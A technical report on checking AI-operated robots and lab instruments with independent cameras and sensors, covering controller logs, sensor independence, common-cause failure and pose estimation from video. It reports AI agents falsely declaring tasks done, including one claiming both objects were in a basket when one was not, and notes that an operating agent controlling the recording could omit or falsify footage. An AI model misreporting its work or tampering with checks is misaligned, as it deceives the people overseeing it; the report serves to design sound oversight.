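# Checking the physical actions of AI-operated equipment with independent cameras and other external sensors

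## What a machine was told, what it reported and what it did

Robots, laboratory instruments and machine tools keep records of their own work. The controller of a robot arm (the computer that drives its motors) stores the commands it received, the positions its motors reached and the steps it marked as finished. This controller log is often the only account of what happened. An external camera, which is separate from the equipment and which the equipment does not use to act, can provide another. Its images allow state inference, which means working out the physical state (the location and condition of the machine and the objects around it at a given moment) from pictures or other sensor readings.

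The machine's operator may now be an AI system. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, as it controlled robots by writing numerical targets for the arm and gripper. The model had no training for the particular task. Such an agent issues the commands, reads the log and then reports that the job is done.

An agent's announcement that it has finished a task is often wrong. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 manipulation tasks from the physical trajectory and hid the score from the agent. Agents frequently declared success despite failures they could have observed. *ICLWorld* (2026) sorts failed robot runs by how they ended. GPT-6 Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed runs and gave up in the other 76%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declared the task done in 45% of its failed runs. These agents had camera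 views and misjudged them, so a camera is not a reliable check if the AI operating the equipment also interprets the images.

### Four things that can differ

Suppose a laboratory arm carries a plate, a flat plastic tray of small wells for liquid samples, from slot 1 to slot 3. The command is the instruction to fetch the plate and set it down. The controller log records that the arm reached its target, the gripper opened and the step finished. The movement is the path the arm and the plate took through the room. The result is that the plate now sits level in slot 3 with its samples intact. Usually all four agree, and people get used to treating the log as if it were the result.

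| Case | Controller log | Movement | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal transfer | Target reached, plate placed | Arm and plate travel together | Plate in slot 3 |
| Empty grip | Target reached, plate placed | Arm travels alone | Plate still in slot 1 |
| Slip on the way | Target reached, plate placed | Plate leaves the gripper halfway | Plate on the bench |
| Failed release | Gripper opened, plate placed | Arm carries the plate away again | Slot 3 empty |
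| Lost reply | Time-out, step failed | Arm and plate travel together | Plate in slot 3 |

The command is the same in every row. In the last row, the log records a failure although the arm moved the plate, so an operator who trusts the log may send the arm to fetch a plate that is no longer there.

Developers who connect AI agents to robots warn the agents about most of these cases. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents direct access to the standard software of simulated robots, along with a short manual. According to the manual, a request to convert a hand position into joint angles can fail with no error message and no motion, so the agent must check the joint readings to confirm that the arm moved. The arm may not have reached its target exactly even if the command returned a result. A motion may also have succeeded despite a time-out, so the agent should check before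 it sends the command again.

Even an accurate joint reading is only indirect evidence of movement. It comes from an encoder, which measures how far a shaft has turned. The controller calculates the hand's position from the joint angles and the arm's known dimensions, assuming the base has not moved. In some of Chu and colleagues' simulated kitchen tasks, contact forces pushed the robot's wheeled base by 0.15 to 0.39 m. Joint angles alone would have placed the hand that far from its true position. A planned path is even weaker evidence. The agent instructions in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) include a reminder that the listed points of a path describe the plan and are not a measured trajectory.

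The widest gap is between the movement and its effect on objects. *Real2Gym* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents operate a physical Franka arm, a common research robot. Under their instructions, neither a closed gripper nor a successful software call counts as proof that the robot is holding anything. The agent must inspect the camera images and the gripper reading before it lifts, keep measured positions separate from requested ones, and report failure or uncertainty when it cannot establish success. The gripper tool's description in *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires later observations to show that the object rises stably with the hand.

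*A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (2026) lists ways a grasp can go wrong: the gripper may close on nothing, the object may slip during the lift, or the robot may pick up a look-alike. Release can also fail, since a wide object can stay wedged between the fingers after a command to open them fully. In *Labference* (2026), a laboratory benchmark, the AI agent chose the correct calibration weight in all ten trials but completed the task in eight. The evaluation notes link the failures to grips that let the weight slip or fall.

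The log still has some value here, because a gripper that meets an object stops before its fingers touch. Chu and colleagues tell their agents to treat the remaining gap as evidence of a grasp, but that evidence holds only for the moment of the reading. In one of their simulated runs, the gap around a drinking straw shrank from 14 mm to 1 mm during a single drive across the room. The gap also doesn't show which object the gripper is holding. In another run, the agent had to put a can of alphabet soup and a box of cream cheese in a basket. It picked up a tomato can by mistake, checked that two items were in the basket, and reported "Done — both objects are in the basket" while the soup was still on the table.

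Manuals of this kind show which mistakes developers expect. Measuring how often those mistakes occur requires an experiment that leaves the machine's own feedback on and adds a check of the result.

### A farm robot with two levels of checking

*Agibot* (Islam, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a 4.6 kg wheeled robot of the same name from Mississippi State University. The robot drops seeds into containers and topples selected plants; the tests used imitation seeds and 3D-printed plants. Encoders on the wheels and in the servos (motors with built-in position sensors) confirm that each part has moved as commanded before the next step begins. If a wheel turns too little, the controller raises the power. A lamp and a light sensor confirm that a seed has dropped into the loading cavity. These checks show only whether the robot's mechanisms worked as commanded. If a wheel spun in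 loose soil, its encoder would still record the correct rotation even though the robot had not moved, and the servo readings would not show whether a seed had missed its container.

After each action, the robot inspects the target with the upper of its two cameras, and an image model classifies whether the seed is in the container or whether the plant is still standing. The robot accepts a classification only when several consecutive frames agree, and it repeats the action if it did not have the intended result.

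The team compared runs with and without this camera check under five conditions of light and soil, with 26 actions in each run. The wheel and servo feedback stayed on throughout. Of the 650 actions in each group, 21 failed without the check and 6 failed with it. The check added 63 to 80 seconds to runs that otherwise took eight to ten minutes.

One run without the check stopped about 85% of the way round the course, so a few of the 21 failures may be actions that the robot never attempted. The team did not log how often the check triggered a retry, so the net gain of 15 actions does not show how many failures the camera missed or how many successful actions the robot repeated unnecessarily. Still, the failure rate of around 3% with every motor sensor working fairly illustrates what command feedback leaves out.

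Agibot's camera is mounted on the robot, which also uses it to steer, so it is not an external camera as this report uses the term. Mud on the lens could interfere with both the driving and the inspection. The problem of independence is how much a second sensor can share with the first and still be a separate check.

### Setup, movement and outcome

The statement "the robot did the transfer correctly" combines several claims that need different evidence. Some are about the starting setup, namely that the plate in slot 1 held the right samples and that slot 3 was empty. Others are about the path, speed and timing of the movement. The rest are about the outcome, or the state the machine left things in.

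Claims about the setup are easy to neglect because software tends to run without checking the setup. Ren and colleagues use a command named "reset" in both of their environments. In simulation, it puts the robot and all the objects back in their starting places. On the physical arm, it only refreshes the sensor readings, without moving the arm home, changing the gripper or putting any object back. A log entry showing that "reset" succeeded would therefore mean a clean start only in simulation. The soup can error was also a failure of setup, because the agent never established which can was which, and inspecting where the items ended up could not make up for that.

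Checking a claim about movement requires a series of observations with reliable times. Ren and colleagues caution that their images and robot readings do not come from the same instant, and advise the agent to prefer observations made after motion has settled. That advice is sensible for judging an outcome, but it does not help establish how fast the plate was travelling or whether it struck something on the way.

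Outcomes are often hard to check because they are described imprecisely. In 14 simulated runs, Chu and colleagues' agents pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the benchmark counted a drawer as open only beyond 140 mm. Even a perfect measurement would not have resolved that disagreement. "Placed in slot 3" is also imprecise until somebody specifies how far off centre the plate may sit, how much it may tilt and which way round it must face.

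Proof of one kind of claim is not proof of another. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports failed tasks in which the robot had completed its motions. The hand reached the commanded pose (its position and orientation in three dimensions), but the objects did not end up in the required relation. Tasks can also succeed despite failed actions. Du and colleagues judged every action against the agent's stated intention and found at least one failed action in 49.8% of the successful runs. This may not matter if a robot fumbles a block on a table and tries again, but if a sample plate falls and spills before going into the correct slot, the experiment is ruined even though the plate's final position is correct.

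### The plate transfer in numbers

A video is a sequence of still pictures, or frames, and the frame rate is the number of frames per second. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel records the brightness and colour of the light from one small patch of the scene. The sensor collects light for each frame over a short interval called the exposure, and anything that moves during that interval smears across the picture. Many cameras expose their rows of pixels one after another instead of all at once, which is called a rolling shutter. The delay between the first row and the last is the readout time.

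Suppose that the arm carries its plate 400 mm at 0.5 m/s, that neighbouring slots are 150 mm apart, and that the controller logs the time of placement. An external camera 1.5 m away records 30 frames a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with a readout time of 20 ms. Its focal length, roughly the distance from the lens to the sensor, is 1,400 pixel widths.

That last figure converts pixels into millimetres. For a surface that faces the camera squarely, the width that one pixel covers is the distance divided by the focal length:

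1,500 mm ÷ 1,400 = about 1.1 mm

The whole picture then spans roughly 2.1 m by 1.2 m at the distance of the plate, enough to show the entire transfer. Neighbouring slots appear 140 pixels apart, so with a clear view, the image can show which slot received the plate even if the plate's measured position is off by many pixels. It is much harder to detect that the plate sits 1 mm too high on the rim of its slot, because 1 mm is only about one pixel in the image.

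The camera's timing also limits what it can confirm. At 30 frames per second, the plate moves about 17 mm, or 16 pixels, between frames when travelling at 0.5 m/s. The 400 mm journey takes 0.8 seconds at that speed and fills 24 frames, though a real arm would take somewhat longer because it speeds up and brakes. Each millisecond of exposure blurs the moving plate by half a millimetre. The plate also moves 10 mm during the 20 ms readout, so the top and bottom rows of a single frame show the scene at noticeably different moments. Because frames are 33 ms apart, finding the first one that shows the plate at rest cannot confirm a logged placement time to the millisecond.

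## When a second sensor counts as independent

Two checks are independent to the extent that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no likelier. Suppose a plate lies on the bench while the controller log records it as placed. The log has missed a failure, and the value of an external camera now depends on how often it misses the failures that the log has already missed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write this as a product:

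chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses when the first has missed

The camera and the log are fully independent checks if the camera is no more likely to miss the failures the log misses than it is to miss other failures. If it misses every failure the log misses, it adds nothing, however well it detects the others. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses a factor c to measure this, and defines two sensing systems as approximately independent if they fail together at most c times as often as full independence would predict.

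### The argument for a second sensor

The usual case for adding a camera needs four premises:

1. The log passes some failed actions.
2. The camera catches most failed actions.
3. The camera is no worse at catching the failures that the log passes than at catching the rest.
4. When the camera and the log disagree, somebody notices and acts.

If all four hold, the miss rates multiply and the combined check is far better than either check alone. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this argument for automated vehicles. If either of two sensing systems can drive the car alone, and each fails with probability p, both fail at once with probability p × p. With p at 2 in 100,000, that is 4 in 10 billion. The paper also distinguishes independence from redundancy. A car that merges camera, radar and laser readings into one picture of the road has redundancy because the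 fields of view overlap, but mud on the camera lens can still spoil the merged picture.

Ordinary testing can show whether the log records failed actions as successful and whether the camera catches them. But the camera is only a check if someone compares its footage with the log, and it is less certain that anyone will act on a disagreement. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs and the tasks weren't physical, so the percentages may not carry over to robots.

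That leaves the premise that the camera does equally well on the failures that fooled the log, which is where the argument usually breaks.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single event that makes two supposedly separate checks fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such events can undo the effect of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with developing most of the methods for dealing with these failures.

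Suppose the log misses 2% of 10,000 failed plate transfers, or 200. A camera with a 5% miss rate, if fully independent, would also miss 10 of those 200, leaving 0.1% of the 10,000 failures undetected. But suppose one in five of the log's misses has a cause that also makes the camera miss the failure. The camera would then miss all 40 of these and 5% of the other 160, which is 8. That leaves 48 failures undetected, or about 0.5%.

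| Case | Log misses with a shared cause | Other log misses the camera also misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent, camera misses 5% | 0 | 10 of 200 | 0.10% |
| One in five shared, camera misses 5% of the rest | 40 | 8 of 160 | 0.48% |
| One in five shared, camera misses 1% of the rest | 40 | 1.6 of 160 | 0.42% |
| One in ten shared, camera misses 5% of the rest | 20 | 9 of 180 | 0.29% |

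Buying a much better camera barely helps, since the 40 shared failures remain. Halving the shared cause helps three times as much.

The dependence is also hard to notice. In the second row, the camera misses 24% of the failures that the log missed, but if the shared cause affects no other failures, the camera's miss rate over all 10,000 failures rises only from 5% to 5.4%. A test on ordinary failures would hardly detect that increase. A better test uses failures that the log misses, such as staged empty grips and slips. In 60 such failures, an independent camera should miss about 3 and the camera in the second row about 14. This test still covers only the shared causes that the tester thought to include.

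The "one in five" corresponds to what reliability engineers call a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to the whole group. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recommends the beta-factor model mainly where data are scarce. It uses a more detailed model itself, with separate probabilities for two, three or more components failing together. Its analysts can estimate these probabilities from decades of failure reports, whereas the one in five here is only an assumption. Developers of automated vehicles face the same problem. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says that those who want credit for redundant channels should verify that the channels are independent or account for the dependence in their statistics.

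Separating components seems to make them less likely to fail from a common cause. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. For now it tells analysts to cut the relevant probabilities to a tenth, not to zero, when the components are in different units.

### What the log and the camera can share

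Using different technology doesn't guarantee that two sensors are independent. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed on both motor-driven and steam-turbine-driven pumps, which had similar seals. A US engineering standard for nuclear risk models, which the NRC cites in its handbook, requires developers to consider shared service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. The handbook notes that no guidance yet explains how to apply these factors, and that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. A log and a camera can share the following things.

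The most obvious thing two checks can share is the sensor itself. A second program that reads the same joint encoder can only catch errors in the first program's calculations. If the encoder slips on its shaft, both programs calculate the same wrong angle.

Power and network faults are often less dangerous, because an outage that stops both the controller and the camera leaves a visible gap. But if the checking software treats "no verdict" as a pass, it misses the problem. A frozen video stream is worse, because the last good picture stays on the screen and looks current.

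A camera that takes its time from the controller also takes on the controller's timing errors. If the controller's clock is two seconds slow, the timestamps in the video and the log will match, but both will be wrong. Calibration can also pass errors from the controller to the camera. Engineers often locate a camera by moving the arm through a series of positions and photographing a pattern on its hand. If the controller has the wrong length for part of the arm, some of that error can enter the camera's coordinates, and the camera's measurements will then tend to match wrong positions in the log. Locating the camera from fixed marks on the bench, measured with a separate instrument, avoids this.

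A camera check also depends on an expected state, a description of what the picture should show, which is easy to overlook because it isn't a sensor. Suppose the experiment calls for a plate in slot 4 but the job file says slot 3. The arm puts the plate in slot 3, the log records slot 3, and the camera finds the plate there. Both readings are accurate and match the job file, so both checks pass even though the transfer failed. A labware checker that compares a photograph with the planned layout would likewise miss an error in the plan. The remedy is to take the expected state from the person who ordered the work, before the operating agent has interpreted the order.

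A second sensor's independence also depends on who controls the recording. Anyone who can start, stop, trim or delete the video can decide which actions get a second check. An operating agent with that access could leave out a failed attempt without altering any frames, or it could falsify the footage.

### The model that interprets the images

Most camera checks now end with an AI model that looks at the pictures. The evidence suggests that using a different model from the operator's, a natural precaution, helps less than one would hope.

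Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers on small academic datasets and varied their training data, architecture and starting weights. Even the most dissimilar networks had errors with a correlation of nearly 0.60, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors always coincide. If two checks each miss 5% of failures, a correlation of 0.60 means that both miss about 3.1% of failures, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The team could train the correlation down to zero, but this made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the overlap in errors more than separate training did, but did not make the errors independent. These were toy problems, but the results suggest spending on a second viewpoint for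 a robot cell before a second model.

Current models show the same pattern on text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two written answers. The three models come from different companies and were right 91–93% of the time, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six leading models in the study, errors overlapped about as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, cut the error correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The 7.7 figure may not apply to photographs of plates, but the result shows that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent.

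### Three hard cases

A wrist camera can be a fairly independent check on one claim and hardly independent on another. It is mounted on the arm near the gripper and shares the arm's power and cabling. The robot usually steers by it, and software often calculates its position from the joint encoders. It is still a useful second check on whether the fingers are holding a plate, because the camera detects light while the motor readings show the motor stalling against an object, and these are different physical processes. But unless a slot label is in view, working out which slot the plate is in requires knowing where the camera was, and that comes from the same joint angles as the log. In the simulated kitchens where contact pushed the robot's base by up to 0.39 m, a wrist camera position based on joint angles would have been off by the full amount.

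An outside camera whose feed the robot also uses is a better check for mechanical faults. If the plate slips or wedges between the fingers, the picture shows it. The camera is less reliable for catching failures that the picture itself caused. If a reflection makes an empty patch of bench look like a seated plate and the robot moves on, the same reflection can mislead a checker that receives the same frame. Frames that mislead the checker will therefore be overrepresented among the robot's failures, which raises the camera's miss rate on those failures even when the camera is working properly. This is why an external camera, in the strict sense, is one that the equipment doesn't use to act. Adding a second camera at another angle that feeds only the checker removes much of the problem.

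The hardest case is a checker that runs the same model as the operator. Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, built a system of this kind for RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated robot tasks that require memory. GPT-6 Astra plans each step, and a smaller model turns the plan into movement. A third model, a version of Qwen3-VL-4B that the team trained for this role, monitors for completion. After every 16 simulation steps, it receives ten images: eight recent frames from the front camera, one from when the current command began, and one from the wrist.

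In one task, the robot must press two different buttons before it picks up a container. When the monitor reports the second press, Astra reviews the report before the robot may move on. Astra is instructed to treat the report as "an unverified claim" and past commands as intentions, not as evidence of what happened. If the images are ambiguous, Astra must answer "false", and the robot then continues with the same command.

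The review is partly independent of the monitor. Astra is a different model, and it receives every frame since the start of the run, while the monitor's recent frames span at most 21 steps. Wang and colleagues argue that a judge adds most when it uses evidence that the worker did not, and the older frames are such evidence. But both checks rely on the same front and wrist cameras, so neither can detect a button hidden from those cameras. Both also use the same wording of the current command, and Astra's request includes a progress record that the monitor's earlier verdicts helped to fill.

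The review is much less independent of the planner, because Astra is also the planner. If Astra picked the wrong button when it wrote the command, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the press. The instructions offer some protection by requiring the second button to differ from the first. Astra also keeps no memory between calls, so the planner's reasoning doesn't carry over to the review.

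*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a small experiment that compared reviews by the original model in a fresh session with reviews by a strong outside model. The models reviewed 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. The outside model did not score significantly better, but the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer.

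Chen and colleagues' robot succeeded in 42 of 50 attempts at the button task. The researchers did not run the robot without the review or measure how often the monitor was wrong during operation, so the score does not show how many false reports Astra caught.

### Checking one controller against another

Industrial plants can get a second check without adding a sensor. A large plant has many controllers, each with its own instruments, and the physical process links their readings. If one controller opens a valve and reports it closed, the tank downstream fills and another controller measures the rising level. Adepu, Brasser and colleagues built SCADMAN, a monitor that uses this principle to detect controllers that an attacker has taken over (*Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2018).

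SCADMAN predicts each tank's next level from its current level, inflow and outflow. It also runs a merged copy of all the controllers' programs to predict which commands the controllers should issue. It raises an alarm if a reported reading or command falls outside the predicted range.

SCADMAN detected all 36 attacks in seven days of data from a working six-stage water treatment plant with one controller per stage. A first version had a false-alarm rate of 0.36%, because real valves sometimes opened or closed slightly earlier or later than the model predicted. Allowing a margin of error in the readings removed the false alarms at the normal threshold, a 5 mm deviation in tank level.

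The method depends on at least one uncompromised controller with a physical link to the compromised one. If a single controller supplies all the data, an attacker can make all of it consistent. A lone robot arm is close to this case. Its commands, joint readings and completed steps all come from one controller, so comparing them with one another proves little. A balance under slot 3 with its own controller would add an independent check, because it should register the plate's weight when the log records a placement.

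Two of SCADMAN's other limits also apply to cameras. When SCADMAN detects an inconsistency, it can't tell which controller is at fault. Similarly, a disagreement between a log and a video doesn't show which one is wrong. Adepu and colleagues also assume that the monitor runs on an isolated, protected computer and receives its data over a secure network. A camera check needs the same protection, because otherwise whoever controls the robot may also control the result of the check.

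### Why the on-board check is still worth having

On-board checks are still useful, partly because an on-board camera can get closer to the work. In the plate example, the external camera covers about 1.1 mm per pixel from 1.5 m away. The same camera on the wrist, 150 mm from the plate, would cover about 0.11 mm per pixel, so a plate sitting 1 mm too high would appear about nine pixels out of place instead of one.

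An on-board check can also stop the action, while a later review of the recording can only show that the samples have spilled. Wang and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate the value of early correction. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, about one run in ten avoids permanent failure for 100 steps. If each step also brings a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, about six in ten do. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the size of the effect explains why engineers put checks inside the control loop.

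If a robot retries until its on-board check passes, each failed attempt gives the check another chance to pass a failure by mistake. Suppose a worn gripper can't seat the plate at all, and the check wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts. If its errors on separate attempts are unrelated, the chance that the robot stops on a false pass within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Now suppose an external camera also misses 5% of failures but plays no part in the retries. If it shares no causes of error with the on-board check, its chance of missing the failure that the check passed is still only 5%.

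## Recovering position and movement from video

To compare a video with a controller log, software has to turn pixels into positions in the room. Light travels in a straight line from each point of the scene, through the lens, to the sensor, so whatever appears at a given pixel lies somewhere along one line running out from the camera. The hard part is working out its distance from the camera.

### From the room to the image and back

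The usual description of this geometry is the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single tiny hole. Let X be how far a point lies to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y how far below it, and Z how far in front of the camera. The point then appears in column u and row v of the image:

u = f × X ÷ Z + u₀

v = f × Y ÷ Z + v₀

Here f is the focal length in pixel widths, and u₀ and v₀ are the column and row of the point straight ahead of the camera.

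Engineers normally measure positions from the robot's base or a corner of the bench, not from the camera, so software first has to rotate and shift them. OpenCV's *Camera Calibration and 3D Reconstruction*, a manual page for a widely used vision library, puts everything into one equation:

s × (u, v, 1) = A × [R | t] × (X, Y, Z, 1)

This time X, Y and Z give the point's position in the room. R is the rotation, t is the shift, and A is a small grid of numbers that contains f, u₀ and v₀. The factor s is the point's distance in front of the camera. Camera calibration means measuring A, R and t. Lens distortion bends straight lines in the image. The equation doesn't account for this, so software must correct it first.

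In the plate example, f is 1,400 and the camera is 1,500 mm away. A corner of the plate 300 mm to the right of the line of sight appears 1,400 × 300 ÷ 1,500 = 280 pixels right of centre. A point 600 mm to the right and 3,000 mm away also appears there, as does every other point on the same line from the camera. The equation gives exactly one pixel for each point in the room, but a pixel gives only the ratios X ÷ Z and Y ÷ Z, which fix the point's direction and not its distance. A half-size copy of the robot and its bench, at half the distance, would produce an identical picture.

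### Recovering the distance

One remedy is to use an object of known size. If an object of width W faces the camera and appears w pixels wide, its distance is f × W ÷ w. If the plate is 128 mm long, it appears about 119 pixels long at a distance of 1,500 mm. An error of one pixel in that length changes the calculated distance by about 13 mm, while an error of one pixel in the plate's sideways position shifts the result by only 1.1 mm. A single camera therefore measures position across its view much more accurately than distance.

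A second camera gives a second line, and the object lies where the two lines meet. If the cameras point the same way and stand a distance b apart, the object appears at different columns in the two images, and its distance is f × b ÷ d, where d is the difference in columns. With cameras 500 mm apart, d is about 467 pixels for the plate, and a one-pixel error in d changes the calculated distance by about 3 mm. The two lines rarely meet exactly, so software takes the point closest to both. A large gap between them suggests that a camera has moved or that the software has matched two different points. If the plate is moving, both cameras must take their pictures at the same moment.

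Depth sensors measure distance directly. A lidar, for example, times a reflected pulse of laser light. *Mapping and Localization Using LiDAR Fiducial Markers* (2025) compares a lidar with a camera at locating a printed marker 16.4 cm across, using a motion-capture system as the reference. At 2 m, the camera's estimate of the marker's position was off by 16 mm along two axes and 34 mm along the third. Both sensors became less accurate with distance, but the camera's accuracy fell faster. Depth sensors have trouble with laboratory equipment made of clear plastic or glass, which lets much of the light through.

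The distance problem also affects measurements of movement. Software calculates speed by dividing the change in position by the time between frames. The plate moves about 17 mm between frames, so if each sideways position has an error of about one pixel, the calculated speed is uncertain by about 9% over one pair of frames, falling to about 1% over ten frame intervals. If the plate moves straight towards the camera and the software relies on the plate's apparent length, the error from one pair of frames is about 18 mm, which is more than the plate has moved. For checking a path or a speed, placing the camera side-on to the movement is better than buying one with more pixels.

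### Pose from known points

The plate's full pose consists of six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation, which includes whether it is level and which way round it is. Each recognisable point on the plate gives two equations, one for its column in the image and one for its row. Three points give six equations, but more than one pose can satisfy them. A fourth point usually determines which pose is correct.

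Software finds an object's pose (its position and orientation) by solving the perspective-n-point problem. It finds known points on the object in the image, pairs each one with its coordinates on the object in millimetres, and searches for the pose that would project the points closest to where they appear. Because the coordinates give the object's real size, the result includes its distance from the camera.

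The corners of a clear plastic plate are hard to find in an image, so engineers often attach a fiducial marker, a printed pattern of known size whose pose software can compute from an image. The common designs, AprilTag and ArUco, are black-and-white squares containing a code that identifies the tag and shows which way up it is. The square's four corners are the points used to compute the pose.

When a flat tag nearly faces the camera, software can mistake its pose for the mirror image, in which the tag tilts the opposite way. For example, a 35 mm tag at 1.5 m appears about 33 pixels wide. Tilting it by 20 degrees makes it look about 2 pixels shorter, which software can measure, but tilting it 20 degrees the other way shortens it by the same amount. Only the edge lengths show the direction, because the nearer edge looks longer than the farther one. Here they differ by about a quarter of a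 pixel, so a slight error in finding the corners can produce the wrong pose.

Wakiuchi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) measured this effect at close range in *quARtet Marker*. A robot held a 35 mm tag about 220 mm from a fixed camera and moved it by known amounts. When the tag faced the camera, its estimated orientation was off by 2.18 degrees on average, and the position error over a grid of positions was 1.50 mm (root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight). The team then fitted four smaller tags into the same area and tilted each by 18 degrees so that none faced the camera directly. The orientation error fell to 0.24–0.47 degrees and the position error to 0.17–0.20 mm, depending on the layout.

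The analysis calculated those errors relative to the robot's own commands, after removing any constant offset. They therefore show how consistently the marker followed changes in pose, but not whether its absolute position was right. The marker can also interfere with the work. The layout with the smallest errors had no flat strips for the gripper to hold, and in a test with a plastic block it slipped about a hundred times more than a flat tag.

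An external camera usually has to work from farther away. Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *BlobBoards*, photographed panels of markers from 1, 2 and 3 m and compared the results with motion capture. They designed a marker with hundreds of blurred dots in place of the four corners used by AprilTag. Its median position error was 3.6 mm for markers 4 cm wide and 5.0 mm for markers 12 cm wide. AprilTag's errors were about 33 mm and 17 mm, or 9.1 and 3.3 times as large. AprilTag also produced 124 orientation errors of more than 10 degrees, compared with 33 for the dotted markers. Of AprilTag's 124 errors, 94 occurred at 3 m and 3 at 1 m.

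The team used 12-megapixel photographs, which have about six times as many pixels as a frame in the plate example, so an ordinary video camera would probably do worse. Processing the dotted markers took about 2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 0.1 seconds for AprilTag on an ordinary processor. Two seconds would be too slow to stop a robot in mid-movement but acceptable for reviewing a recording.

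### Markers on every link of an arm

A tag on the plate gives the plate's pose but doesn't show what the arm was doing. In *Fiducial Exoskeletons*, Smith, Van Hoorick and colleagues (2026) put a marker on each link (rigid section) of a six-joint arm that costs about $100. Each marker sits on a 3D-printed mount that fits the link in only one way, so the software has the marker's exact position on the link.

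The software first computes the pose of every visible marker from one image, which gives the pose of every link. The marker on the base shows where the camera is relative to the robot. The software then uses the arm's dimensions to search for the joint angles that would put the links closest to their observed poses. The method needs no motor readings and works even when the robot is unplugged.

Such a check suits cheap arms because their gears have backlash, so a joint can turn slightly without changing its encoder reading. These small errors add up along the arm. Smith and colleagues report that their method estimated the pose of the arm's hand with about 75% less error than encoders alone. In their detailed results, which have no units, the position error fell from 0.18 to 0.06 and the orientation error from 1.1 to 0.27. The method located the camera with errors of 5.3 mm and 0.21 degrees.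 In a grasping test, the arm picked up a small puck in 9 of 10 attempts after calibration from a single image, compared with 4 of 10 after the usual manual alignment.

The version that starts its search from the encoder readings gave the best results. The version without encoder readings is safer for an independent check, and it did nearly as well in normal views, with errors of 0.07 and 0.35. It did worse when the researchers hid four of the markers. They drew the estimated robot over the real one and scored the overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. The version without encoder readings scored 0.75, compared with 0.81 for encoder readings alone and 0.87 for the version that started from them. A checker that uses this method should report "cannot tell" when too few markers are in view, instead of using the angles from the log.

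The 75% improvement probably would not carry over to an industrial arm, whose encoders are far more precise. On such an arm, the markers would be more useful for detecting large faults, such as a slipped encoder or a base that has moved.

### Reading an arm without markers

Many recordings show robots with no markers. Software can still estimate the joint angles if it has the robot's geometric description, a file that lists the length of each link, the axis of each joint and how far the joint can turn. Because the file gives the robot's size in metres, the software can also use it to work out the missing distance.

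In the most direct method, software guesses the joint angles and camera position, draws the robot as it would then appear, compares the drawing with the image and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. *Differentiable Robot Rendering* (Liu, Canberk and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the robot's appearance that lets software calculate which adjustments will reduce the difference. On videos of a Franka Panda arm, where each frame started from the answer for the frame before, it reduced joint-angle errors by 32.9% compared with the previous best method. When Smith and colleagues tried the same program on their own images, its estimate of the camera's position was off by 0.74 m and its estimate of the camera's orientation by 109 degrees. They attribute such failures to the program's sensitivity to the first guess. From a poor start, every small adjustment can make the match worse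 even though the guess is still far from correct.

More recent systems train neural networks to make the first estimate. In *OVOK* (Dai, Luo and colleagues, 2026), AI models built such a system. The models wrote measuring tools, trained them on synthetic video of a Panda arm, tested the result and kept only changes that helped. The finished program estimates the focal length, the camera's position and all seven joint angles from ordinary video. The best version, built by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average joint error of 6.04 degrees on 59 real clips and 10.90 degrees on a harder set of 14.

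The same AI models did badly when the researchers asked them for the angles directly. GPT-6.1 Sol was off by 46.9 degrees on the first set and 63.4 on the second, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as badly. In an earlier test, *Training-Free Robot Pose Estimation using Off-the-Shelf Foundational Models* (Liang, 2025) gave models a reference photograph with its correct angles. The models were still off by 23 to 37 degrees, and fewer than 42% of the true angles fell within the ranges they gave. An AI checker that needs a joint angle should therefore run a measuring program instead of judging the angle by eye.

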